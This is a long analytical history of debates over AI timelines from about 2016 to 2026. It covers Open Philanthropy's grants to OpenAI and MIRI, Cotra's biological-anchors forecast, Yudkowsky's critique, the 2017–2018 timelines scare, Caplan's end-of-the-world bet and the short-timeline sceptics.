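On the same page, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The people who had helped persuade Karnofsky that AI might come soon were also close to OpenAI, which gained most from his conclusion.

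Open Philanthropy planned to judge its $30 million grant in 2017 by whether OpenAI was still a leader, whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, and whether the two organizations still agreed about the risks. OpenAI is clearly still a leader, which few people would have confidently predicted in 2017.

The effect on OpenAI's conduct is much harder to find. OpenAI published its Charter, which included the promise to stop competing, while Karnofsky was on the board, but that doesn't show he influenced it. He left the board in 2021. In November 2023, the board dismissed Altman and had to take him back within days, which suggests that one seat could never have given much control. One participant in *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, played down OpenAI's 2023 promise to use a fifth of its computing power to align superhuman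 AI. The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. At the growth rate the participant cites, 4.2 times a year, a fifth of the 2023 total would be less than a tenth of one per cent of the 2027 total. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work in 2024.

In an interview quoted in the same discussion, Karnofsky later explained that the seat was meant to help with governance "at a crucial early time", and acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world. For those people, the money matters as well as the seat. By OpenAI's own figures, donors gave the nonprofit roughly $135 million, so Open Philanthropy may have supplied more than a fifth. The prediction behind the grant was excellent, but it did not imply that giving OpenAI money would make it safer, and there is little evidence that the money did so.

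In 2016, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its best recent work and had four technical advisers and eight outside academics review the papers. Dewey also spent about 100 hours studying the research himself. Open Philanthropy concluded that the total output was about what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made progress, because they would have too little time to discuss the work with its researchers.

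Open Philanthropy declined to give MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years and gave it $500,000 instead. Its advisers had strongly agreed that MIRI's research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within twenty years through deep learning. So the possibility of early AI counted against MIRI, although it helped OpenAI's case.

Support then grew quickly. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* attributes Open Philanthropy's first increase largely to an eminent machine learning researcher's very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a way of giving probabilities to mathematical statements nobody has yet proved. Open Philanthropy also worried less that a big grant would look like an endorsement, because it had made several other grants in the field. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* says that a committee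 set the amount of the next grant and that the basic pros and cons had not changed. Open Philanthropy said the same in 2020. By then MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy to cover about 60 per cent of its budget for two years. Ben Delo, who had co-founded a cryptocurrency exchange, provided $1.46 million of the 2020 grant.

### Biological anchors

In 2020, Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, to work out when human-level AI would arrive. Scott Alexander, reviewing the result in his blog post *Biological Anchors*, explained that it mattered because Open Philanthropy had $20 billion and probably supplied most of the money in AI safety.

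Like the mailing-list forecast of 1996, Cotra's begins with the brain. But she wanted to know when someone could afford to *train* a transformative model, which takes vastly more computing than running one. Her method has four steps:

1. Estimate how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020.
2. Reduce that number each year as algorithms improve. If the requirement starts at C and halves every h years, then after t years it is C ÷ 2^(t/h), down to some limit.
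3. Estimate how many operations the best-funded project could afford, as hardware gets cheaper and budgets grow.
4. For each year, find the probability that the affordable amount exceeds the requirement.

For the first step, she used six hypotheses, each with its own comparison. Three of them involve a neural network of roughly the brain's size, and differ in how long the network must act before it finds out whether it did well. This length of time is the "horizon". A participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* copied out her central figures:

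| Training takes about as much computing as… | Operations needed in 2020 | Halves every | Operations needed by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one human brain does while growing up | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 10²⁶ |
| a brain-sized network needs, short horizon | 10³¹ | 3 years | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| a network with one parameter per byte of the human genome needs | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| a brain-sized network needs, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 3 × 10³¹ |
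| a brain-sized network needs, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10³⁴ |
| all animal brains did during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 10³⁶ |

Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, had taken about 10²³ operations. Cotra weighted each hypothesis, combined them, and got a median date of about 2050 for the arrival of transformative AI.

A simplified calculation makes it easier to see which assumptions matter. Suppose that every two and a half years, algorithms become twice as efficient, hardware prices halve and budgets double. Together these changes yield a factor of eight, or a factor of ten about every 2.8 years. The medium-horizon requirement is eleven and a half factors of ten above GPT-3, so it becomes affordable in about 32 years, or around 2052. The short-horizon requirement is eight factors of ten above GPT-3, which gives 2042. If algorithms improve twice as fast, with no limit on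 their total improvement, the medium-horizon date moves up to 2044.

The choice of anchor therefore matters a great deal, but it has the least evidence behind it. The speed of algorithmic progress also matters, and Cotra had measurements of it. In image recognition, the computing needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months. For a standard type of optimisation problem, the time to a solution on fixed hardware had halved about every 13 months. A rougher estimate from progress in six fields gave halving times between 13 and 36 months. Cotra assumed a halving time of two to three and a half years, which is longer than either of her two clearest measurements.

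She soon revised the forecast. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave transformative AI a 15 per cent chance by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050, with a median of about 2040. Her main reasons were that AI could be transformative while doing less than she had assumed, that short-horizon training might be enough, and that progress had been surprisingly fast. A reader commented that the original forecast had also left out the amount of training data, which later research had shown to matter as well as the size of the network.

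*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later essay on Alexander's blog, concludes that most of Cotra's assumptions were better than her critics' but that her date was about twenty years too late. The essay compares her date with current forecasts, which range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. A median of 2050 has become unpopular, but no event has refuted it, and one contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* still held a median of about 2045 for AI as Cotra had defined it.

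In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the method but still found it very useful. He wanted it to set rough limits, not to pick a year. That is a sensible way to use a model whose inputs range over thirteen orders of magnitude. But people remembered the year 2050, because a single year is much easier to remember than a range.

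### Yudkowsky's charge

In December 2025, a post by Yudkowsky started an argument on LessWrong over whose timelines had aged worse. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he claimed that Open Philanthropy had expected AI in about thirty years and had put the chance of it ruining humanity below 10 per cent. He wrote that these beliefs "were in control of funding" and that Open Philanthropy had promoted them in public at the expense of saner ones.

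Yudkowsky's examples were Cotra's median and a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5 per cent. Carlsmith had broken the disaster into a series of steps, and Yudkowsky thinks doing this makes almost anything look unlikely. He also remembered Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that MIRI's chances of a grant would depend on roughly these views.

He did not find Karnofsky's one-in-ten estimate a convincing defence. He compared it to a scene on a sinking ship, where someone is shouting at the passengers to get to the lifeboats and a man in a very expensive suit stands up to announce a 10 per cent chance of sinking within the week. He wanted evidence from before ChatGPT that people who gave earlier dates or higher estimates of the risk had controlled substantial money or publicity.

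Someone who had worked at CHAI agreed that in 2020 Open Philanthropy's view, if it had a single one, was a median of about thirty years and a risk of about 10 per cent. But they thought this had made little difference to grants for technical research. A grant today might be decisive if AI is coming in 2030, but it matters less if AI is coming in 2050, because many other people will have time to work on making it safe. A funder can therefore believe 2050 is more likely and still spend most of its money preparing for 2030. Another contributor thought most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone toward scenarios with earlier AI and greater danger than Yudkowsky described, and quoted Karnofsky's 2016 post in support.

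Dewey's talk is stronger evidence than anyone's memory because he described this policy eight years before the argument. Together with Karnofsky's post, it refutes the simple version of the charge, that Open Philanthropy chose what to fund based on a median timeline of thirty years. But both men were describing intentions, and they did so before Cotra wrote her report. Nobody in the argument produced a breakdown of grants by intended timeline, which would be hard to make because a fellowship for PhD students is useful on both a 2030 and a 2050 timeline.

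MIRI's own grants fit Yudkowsky's account badly. They grew from $500,000 in 2016 to $7.7 million in 2020, the year of Cotra's report. In its first review, Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI gave catastrophic accidents an unusually high probability, and treated that as a reason to fund it, for the sake of variety. It did complain about MIRI's undiplomatic manner, which it believed had put mainstream researchers off the subject. One participant in the LessWrong discussion had heard that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks and that Open Philanthropy feared for its own credibility. This is a rumour, but the foundation did admit in 2017 that it had worried about what a large grant would signal. We can't tell from this whether Yudkowsky's private conversation took place as he remembers it. Staff may well have told him that their views differed from his and would affect MIRI's funding.

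### Did Open Philanthropy discourage alarm?

Yudkowsky's complaint about publicity has better support. A participant recalled a confidential talk in 2018, given by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy on AI. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but would not say so openly, because they feared others would conclude that AI was important to get into rather than dangerous. If that was common, the public saw a long median timeline while some insiders privately expected AI sooner. But the evidence is one person's memory of one event, and the speakers' fear was reasonable, since a similar belief in AI's importance had helped produce OpenAI.

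Open Philanthropy's defenders said it had published Cotra's report so that others could criticize the reasoning. They also pointed out that many effective altruists at the time expected AI even later than she did, that her footnotes mentioned respected advisers with shorter timelines, and that she changed her own estimate within two years. Oxford researchers, whom Yudkowsky had included in his accusation, replied with much earlier estimates of their own from 2017. The contributor from CHAI remembered an Open Philanthropy staff member refusing to state a belief in case grantees adopted it.

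Yudkowsky wasn't persuaded. He thought applicants would know which opinions helped them get money, whatever the staff did, and that Open Philanthropy's own beliefs had drifted towards whatever its funders and friends found respectable. Two months after ChatGPT appeared, Open Philanthropy published a long report by Tom Davidson, who argued that AI would speed up AI research and so arrive considerably sooner than Cotra had calculated. This is evidence against Yudkowsky's explanation. A report like that took more than a year to write and review, so most of the work must have happened while short timelines were still unfashionable, though this doesn't show how much weight the foundation's leaders gave the report.

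### How far to trust the best available guess

Some of the disagreement was about whether to rely on a weak argument when there is no better one. Yudkowsky had told Cotra, by his own summary, "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false." He saw no reason why engineers should need as much computing as evolution or a growing child, since they don't build things the way nature does. Cotra's supporters answered that comparisons of natural and man-made devices in a few other fields had found roughly similar gaps in performance. The contributor from CHAI admitted that this evidence was slight, an eight-page document, but considered biological anchors less bad than any other way of predicting timelines.

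Another participant thought people should be very wary of an argument described as both "kind of crazy" and the best available. They reasoned that somebody would have come up with a crazy argument for 2050 whatever the true date, so the existence of one is little evidence about 2050. The contributor from CHAI replied that someone who starts with almost no idea can learn a lot from poor evidence, and that a funder who waits for good evidence has also made a decision. But the contributor accepted that adopting the model's output directly, or ignoring other arguments because of it, would usually be a mistake.

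Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, called Cotra's report the best thing ever written on timelines and said everyone should start from her framework. But he thought she had greatly overestimated the computing needed, and his own version gave AGI a good chance of arriving by about 2030. His supporters take this as proof that the framework was useful. Yudkowsky asked why anyone should trust a method that gives 2030 or 2050 depending on who uses it, and suspected that people chose the date first and then looked for numbers to match. His criticism seems right about the date itself, but the framework did make people state which numbers they disagreed about, and some of those, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, can be measured.

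Yudkowsky's dates also drew criticism. He had bet on the world ending by 2030, and in December 2022 he tweeted about whether a child conceived then had a fair chance of living to see kindergarten. From these, one critic inferred that his median was 2028 to 2030. The critic then guessed that Cotra's date of 2050 for transformative AI implied about 2056 for an AI able to kill everyone and run the economy alone, and judged that Yudkowsky would be more accurate if such an AI arrived before 2037 and Cotra if it came later. The midpoint between their dates is closer to 2042, but 2037 is roughly where both would be wrong by the same proportion, counting from 2020. The critic gave 55 per cent to an arrival by 2037, which only slightly favoured Yudkowsky.

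Yudkowsky answered that saying "I don't know" is better than saying a lot of wrong things. That reply would be stronger if he had criticised early and late forecasts alike, but the critic complained that he had pushed back hard against 2050 and hardly at all against very early dates. Even so, a joking tweet and a bet that he called not very serious are poor evidence of his median forecast. Recent opinion has moved in his direction. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), from the *AI 2027* group, reported that the group's timelines had shortened slightly.

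## The timelines scare of 2017–2018

During the December 2025 argument over Open Philanthropy's timelines, the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, mentioned "the Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017". When another participant in the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* asked what that was, MacAskill answered from memory that a couple of leading safety researchers who worked on machine learning had started to argue for timelines of about five years, and that DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero had also frightened people. Many others, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy, expected AGI in ten to twenty years, a forecast that has aged very differently from the five-year one.

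### What set it off

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. People had long cited Go as a game computers would not master soon, and Yudkowsky lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's improvement. The method impressed him more than the victory did. He thought Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, had mainly shown that chess was easier than people supposed, because its techniques were hard to use for anything else. AlphaGo relied on neural networks that had learned to judge positions and suggest moves, and he took this as a sign that existing techniques might go further towards generality than he had expected.

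Two later DeepMind programs strengthened the impression, because taking out human knowledge had made them both stronger and more general. AlphaGo had begun by studying human games, but AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. In December, AlphaZero used nearly the same method, on thousands of specialised chips, to overtake the strongest programs at chess and shogi (Japanese chess) within hours.

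The private argument for five years is harder to reconstruct, because MacAskill didn't name the researchers. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* he credits them with a "scaling-first worldview", the belief that bigger networks with more data and computing power would keep gaining abilities without many new ideas. Sutskever's emails to Musk in July 2017, which put the earliest arrival of AGI between 2023 and 2025, show what such an argument looked like. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post had heard that Dario Amodei once predicted AGI by 2024, but could not find a source and invited correction, so the recollection is too weak to judge anyone's forecast by.

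MIRI's senior staff also decided that short timelines were more likely than they had thought, but the change was modest. In 2017 their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by 2035. In March 2016 Yudkowsky had tried to infer his own timeline from his behaviour, and concluded that he seemed to be planning for AGI in eight to forty years, or between 2024 and 2056. The lower bound was eight years partly because he saw little he could do in less time.

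### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Yudkowsky published his essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" in October 2017, a few days before DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. He began with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Three-quarters of the students who sat alone responded. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough, and students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10 per cent of the time.

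Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so people who glance at one another see only calm faces. Most fire alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. But everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment. He thought people who planned to worry about AGI "later" were waiting for such an alarm, and that none would come.

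Yudkowsky had several reasons. Experts often can't see a breakthrough coming even when they are about to make it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Outsiders know less, so their sense that a technology is far off is even less reliable. Researchers also judge the future by how hard their work feels with present tools, although he reckoned that one graduate student could by then do in a week what the whole field could barely do with neural networks five years earlier.

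He doubted that the confident sceptics had any model of progress. At a conference where a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked for the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One suggested a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other chose Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and said programs then scoring 50 to 60 per cent would not reach 80 or 90. Within months, a program had reached about 70. The forecast narrowly proved right, since programs did not reach 90 per cent until 2019.

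Yudkowsky also cited a survey of 352 researchers by Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues. Asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, one random group gave a 50 per cent chance within 121 years. Another, asked about every *task*, gave 44 years. He concluded that respondents were giving whatever answer sounded respectable. Some readers suggested instead that the first group, having just dated a series of particular jobs, each harder to automate than the last, may have put "all occupations" later still to be consistent. Both explanations suggest that few respondents had thought about the question for long.

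Yudkowsky argued well for preparing early but gave almost no reason to expect a short timeline. If experts say "fifty years" both when a technology is fifty years away and when it is two years away, we can't infer from their estimate whether it is near or far. Someone could have published the same essay in 1967. Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't forecast the date and claimed that nobody else could either. But some readers took the essay as evidence about the date. One wrote that it had raised their probability of short timelines "from very low to plausible", and Raymond Arnold, who worked on LessWrong, listed it among his reasons for expecting AGI within ten to twenty years.

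Sarah Constantin, a mathematician and blogger who expected a longer wait, replied that a secret laboratory might be close to AGI, but that the lack of visible signs was still weak evidence against it. Another commenter argued that our uncertainty might hardly change before AGI arrives. Someone who rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a one should always expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the last roll. The comparison works only if AI progress is as unpredictable as a die. If researchers can measure how much machines can do, they should update their estimates as the measurements change.

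Grace (2021) criticized Yudkowsky's fire alarm metaphor. She cited a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a fire alarm also rang, and people sitting among calm actors still stayed in their seats. She also described a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had apparently been unwilling to leave their meals. If alarms don't reliably free people from embarrassment, the lack of one for AGI matters less than Yudkowsky thought. Grace argued that people usually respond to danger as evidence and argument slowly build up, with a few speaking early and risking ridicule, and that fear of looking foolish slows this process but doesn't stop it. A defender replied that Yudkowsky would surely agree that alarms are rare, and that this was the problem.

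Events since 2017 support Grace's view of how concern spreads. The public worry of 2023 followed ChatGPT and GPT-4, which were real advances in AI, whereas Yudkowsky had expected any general panic to come from something irrelevant, such as a Hollywood film. ChatGPT also impressed millions of people without being AGI, although he had treated an AI that seems clever in conversation as much the same thing as AGI. But respected researchers still disagree about whether AGI is close, as he predicted they would, whatever the machines could do.

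### A hundred dollars on the end of the world

In January 2017, nine months before the essay, Yudkowsky made a bet with Bryan Caplan, an economist who had never lost a public bet and thought the fear of AI was fanciful. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017) sets out the terms. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, since Yudkowsky could not collect after the end of the world. Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030, Greenwich time.

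Most of the terms deal with odd cases. Caplan wins if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". He also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI that stays under that person's control, but not if somebody builds an AGI and releases it. Neither man may argue that we are living in a simulation, or that a hidden AGI is deceiving everybody. If either dies, his heirs take over the bet.

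The bet looks like even odds, and people often describe it that way, but Yudkowsky has the use of the money for thirteen years. Suppose he can earn a real return of r a year. If he gives doom a probability of p, he breaks even when

100 × (1 + r)¹³ = 200 × (1 − p).

With no return, p has to be 50 per cent. With a return of 2 per cent a year it falls to about 35 per cent, and at 5.5 per cent it falls to zero, because the hundred dollars would double by itself. Caplan therefore saw the bet mainly as a wager that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 per cent.

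The bet shows that Yudkowsky took the possibility of the world ending by 2030 seriously, but it doesn't establish a median date. The sum was tiny, and his motive was half-joking: he asked Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit Caplan's amazing record of winning bets to save the world. The bet can also hurt Yudkowsky's reputation but not improve it, because a loss would be public and he wins only if nobody is left to hear about it.

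The bet is still open, with a little over three years to run. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announces a second one with Greg Colburn, the first person since Yudkowsky to accept such terms. Colburn received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date. He must repay double in under four years, a real return of more than 18 per cent a year, so he needs a much higher probability of doom than Yudkowsky did to come out ahead, about 46 per cent if he can earn 2 per cent elsewhere. Caplan still scoffs at the danger, but he concedes that AI has developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected, and says that believers should find it easier now than in 2017 to foresee him losing.

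He adds that he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years. This is a fair challenge to anyone who is certain of doom. It is weaker against someone who gives doom even odds, because that person would have an even chance of having to repay the debt and may prefer to spend the time trying to prevent doom.

### Eight dates from Oxford

The best numbers from the period come from Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2017 he asked some of the institute's well-known staff, not including Bostrom, to each draw a curve showing the probability that AGI would have arrived by each date. They drew their curves without seeing one another's. The eight median dates, which he posted in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. One of the 2034s was Ord's own.

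AGI has not arrived as of late 2026. A rough way of scoring the forecasts is to assume that each person gave AGI the same chance of arriving in every year, and to work out how likely they would have thought its absence at the end of 2026, nine and a half years after the middle of 2017:

| View held in 2017 | Median date | Implied chance of no AGI by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The five-year view | 2022 | 27% |
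| Earliest Oxford date | 2024 | 39% |
| Middle Oxford date | 2034 | 68% |
| Latest Oxford date | 2079 | 90% |

By this calculation, AGI's absence should shift an onlooker's odds by a factor of two and a half from the five-year view towards the 2034 view, but by only a third from the 2034 view towards the 2079 view. The calculation understates the evidence against the five-year view, since people who expect something in five years usually concentrate their probability more heavily on those years. A forecast that gave AGI a 90 per cent chance by 2022 has done far worse. MacAskill gives no probabilities, so it is unclear whether the researchers thought AGI within five years was likely or only plausible.

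Besides the absence of AGI, there is also the rapid growth since 2023 in the length of the tasks that AI completes in METR's tests, which fits 2034 much better than 2079. The researchers with five-year timelines were wrong about the date but right about the method, since today's systems came about through scaling. MacAskill calls them "qualitatively correct" but "quantitatively too aggressive", which is about right.

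Ord thinks the Oxford dates have "held up well". So far they have, but seven of the eight are still in the future, so this mainly means that they agree with current opinion. The middle date is well inside the range that informed people now give. MacAskill, who misremembered Ord's median of seventeen years as fifteen, says he looked into timelines during the scare and now thinks his views at the time were wrong. He doesn't say what those views were, but he says Ord did better.

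Arnold's change of mind was less exact. In early 2018, he wrote in *“Taking AI Risk Seriously” (thoughts by Critch)* that two years earlier he would have guessed "anywhere from 25-100 years", but that now "ten years seems plausible", twenty quite possible and thirty quite likely. His old range began in 2041, and his new dates are 2028, 2038 and 2048. None of these has come, so he can't be proved wrong yet. But AGI by 2028 is now at least as plausible as he said, and a range that excluded everything before 2041 would look careless today.

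### Quit your job, but pace yourself

Arnold wrote the post mainly to pass on advice from Andrew Critch, who had been involved with MIRI and was helping to run both CHAI, Berkeley's AI safety centre, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Arnold had asked him what people who wanted to donate to AI safety should do. Critch advised those with three years of savings to "quit your job and use the money to fund yourself", study AI full-time, work out what needed doing and do it.

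Three years of savings meant enough to live comfortably for three years, but the aim was not to spend it all. People might need between six months and two years, and they would think better if they weren't close to running out of money. The advice was for people who could direct their own study towards a vague goal and wouldn't be abandoning something comparably important. Arnold thought the underlying point was that investing in your ability to think and act was worth more than giving away your last spare dollar.

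Critch's reason was a shortage of people rather than money. He argued that large problems need a hierarchy in which people working on details report to others with a wider view. In AI safety, that hierarchy could be only a couple of layers deep, because hardly anyone understood both the technical theory and the politics between organisations. He couldn't delegate a complicated task and trust that it would get done. A big donor could pay only a few people to spend years learning, and would find it hard to choose them. People who paid for themselves would benefit anyway, because they would at least understand the coming changes.

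He also recommended spending money to save time, because "we may only have 10 years left". He suggested taking taxis to be able to think on the way, having meals delivered, hiring a personal assistant and buying a large monitor. He advised reading about statistics, calculus and linear algebra, then the latest papers from DeepMind and OpenAI.

Arnold ended by warning that ten or twenty years was "still a marathon, not a sprint", and that people who raced for six months and then collapsed would achieve less. He had once reacted to the thought that the world was burning by making himself more and more miserable for three years, and had seen other people do the same. For readers not ready to change their lives, he suggested starting with three hours of thinking about AI, followed by a full weekend.

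Most of this was reasonable given the belief behind it. Arnold defended the advice by suggesting that steps that feel extreme might be right whether the world was going to change in ten years or in fifty, so the case for changing careers would still hold if the date was wrong. The timing was also good, since someone who quit in 2018 and studied for two years would have been ready in 2020, the year of GPT-3 and well before the rush of interest that followed ChatGPT. But individuals bore the risk. If a funder backs ten people and seven achieve nothing, it may still be pleased with the result, but each of the seven has lost two years and a good part of their savings. Nobody seems to have counted how many people took the advice or what became of them.

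One LessWrong user, who had never worked out an explicit timeline, called timelines *the* decision-relevant question. The user argued that at some point they become so short that saving for retirement is pointless and having children may be irresponsible.

### The sceptics

Constantin's *Performance Trends in AI* (January 2017) had the most detailed evidence against a short timeline. She collected measurements of how AI had improved at different tasks to see what deep learning had added. It had caused a sudden jump in image and speech recognition, but she saw no clear jump in strategy games.

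Game programs receive Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means the stronger player's expected score is ten times the weaker's. Chess programs' ratings had risen in a fairly straight line for years. AlphaGo's rating rose at best in a straight line while DeepMind increased its hardware exponentially. She concluded that deep learning mattered in games mostly as a way to turn more computing power into better play, and that faster progress would also require better algorithms.

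Language looked even less promising. Programs were getting steadily better at answering questions and recognizing paraphrases, but deep learning programs were no further ahead than the earlier trend implied, and the best program for recognizing paraphrases didn't use deep learning. Human judges liked Google's new neural translator, but it had no obvious advantage on the standard automatic score. Constantin wondered whether deep learning was better suited to images and audio than to symbols.

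She also thought something was missing. A DeepMind program that played the arcade game Breakout had creatively learned to tunnel through the wall of bricks and hit it from behind. But it moved its bat in jerks and didn't wait where the ball was going to land, so it evidently hadn't formed the concept that a ball bounces off at the angle at which it arrives. That October, in *Distinctions in Types of Thought*, Constantin (2017) suggested that machine learning was "simply not touching" some functions of the human mind. One distinction she examined was between effortless and effortful thought, and she quoted the psychologist William James, who considered attention and effort the same thing.

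Arnold thought her argument was the strongest he had seen that AGI wasn't imminent, but it didn't comfort him much. Even if she was right, he thought, the change might begin in earnest in a couple of decades and then happen too fast for people to recover from their mistakes.

Constantin corrected part of her first essay, where she had written that progress in image recognition was slowing down because accuracy was rising by smaller and smaller steps. But accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, and a program that goes from 80 to 90 to 95 per cent has halved its errors each time, so its progress is steady even though the second gain is half as big. When she measured the logarithm of the error rate instead, the slowdown disappeared. Constantin (2017), in *More on Progress in Image Recognition*, repeated the measurement on six sets of test images and found improvement on all but possibly one. She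 noted that such steady progress meant roughly constant returns to computing power, so scaling up was not much of an obstacle. This was close to what the five-year researchers were saying in private.

Her claim about language was the first to fail. In June 2017, five months after she published it, researchers at Google described the transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-2, ChatGPT and nearly every leading language model since. The most general AI systems came out of work on language, where deep learning had seemed to add nothing. Her data were sound but ended just before this change. Her argument about missing concepts is harder to settle, because people still dispute whether language models understand anything. But many models now work through a problem at length before they answer, which is at least a good imitation of effortful thought.

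Tobias Baumann, who works on preventing large-scale future suffering, wrote the most systematic reply to the scare. In *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018), he argued against giving AGI a 10 per cent chance within ten years, and put it at 1 or 2 per cent at most. If AGI were that close, he reasoned, there should be ground-breaking results all the time. AlphaGo's victory was already more than two years old, and he had seen nothing comparable since. His example of a real breakthrough would be a program that trained on one game and then played many others well.

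He didn't expect progress to speed up enough either. AI might one day improve itself, but it would have to be highly intelligent first, so self-improvement couldn't explain how it got there. Technologies that attract serious investment usually improve smoothly, as the top speed of cars did. A sudden leap is even less likely if intelligence is a large collection of separate skills. More money might help a little, but AI already had plenty, the bottleneck was probably talented researchers, and some people thought interest in AI was about to collapse.

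Many people defended the 10 per cent estimate by saying that nobody knows. Baumann answered that we are equally ignorant about advanced nanotechnology, nuclear war and the collapse of the financial system. If twenty such events are independent and each has a 10 per cent chance of happening in the next ten years, the chance of at least one is 88 per cent, which history doesn't support. He also saw little reason to defer to others, because machine learning researchers gave short timelines some weight in surveys but dismissed them in conversation, effective altruists who studied AI were people who already thought it urgent, and market prices gave no sign that investors expected AGI.

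Baumann's ten years end in late 2028, and the absence of AGI by then would favour his estimate only slightly over one of 10 per cent. His reasons can be checked sooner, and most have aged badly. OpenAI announced GPT-2 a few months after he wrote. Nobody reached general ability by his route, from one game to many, but models trained only to predict text could later translate, summarise and write programs, which is transfer on a larger scale than he asked for. The collapse of interest never came, and more money did lead to progress because it paid for computing power.

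Baumann was right that progress would be fairly smooth, but wrong to assume that it would therefore be slow. One reader told him that the computing power used in the largest experiments had been doubling every three and a half months since 2012, a smooth trend but a far faster one than the improvement in the speed of cars. The markets were also a poor guide. According to a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Open Philanthropy's advisers earned unusually high returns by betting that AI would advance faster than investors expected. Baumann's argument about ignorance is still good, but it doesn't apply to people such as Karnofsky, who had specific reasons for his estimate of 10 per cent and gave other technologies lower probabilities.

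A discussion under *Thoughts on short timelines* shows what a better test might have looked like. In 2019 a reader gave AGI at least a 20 per cent chance by 2030 and offered to bet on nearer events. He predicted that within a decade AI would write news that readers couldn't reliably tell from a journalist's and would do high-school mathematics. Both happened in about half that time, but his opponent, another sceptic, had declined to dispute either prediction. The opponent thought the hard part was coordinating many skills, and suggested the whole job of a company executive as a test, which no AI has passed. He had also said he would be extremely impressed by a program that learned Atari games in about as many tries as a person needs, which EfficientZero roughly did in 2021.

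### Following the herd

In *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)*, Arnold admitted that a "somewhat embarrassing chunk" of his timelines rested on what intelligent people he respected seemed to think. He saw a decent chance that those people were caught in an information cascade, in which each person adopts a belief because others hold it, making it look better supported to the next person. He had also learned to give Critch the benefit of the doubt, because Critch's claims often sounded ridiculous at first but made sense after an hour or two of argument.

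Ben Pace, a colleague of Arnold's at LessWrong, described the danger more fully in December 2019. He thought many people believed in short timelines because they had seen their leaders become frightened. He compared them to a herd running from a jaguar that most of the animals haven't seen. He wrote that following can be sensible, and that he did it himself at railway stations, where fifty people will walk to a new platform because the few who can see the board have started moving. But when anyone asked the leaders about the jaguar, they wouldn't answer. People at several organisations had advised against sharing information about timelines. He recalled people going quiet on the subject from around the time of the Future of Life Institute's second AI conference, in January 2017, well before MIRI made secrecy the default for its research.

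Pace thought short timelines had some basis. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had explained his reasoning in public at length, and that MIRI had announced its change of view. But the person who had raised the subject replied that they had privately heard of much shorter timelines, held with greater confidence, than the public statements expressed. An anonymous post blamed a single outside researcher for misleading MIRI's leaders. One reader called the idea that MIRI was deferring to that researcher "not even remotely reasonable". The denial surprised Pace, who had half believed a similar rumour for two years.

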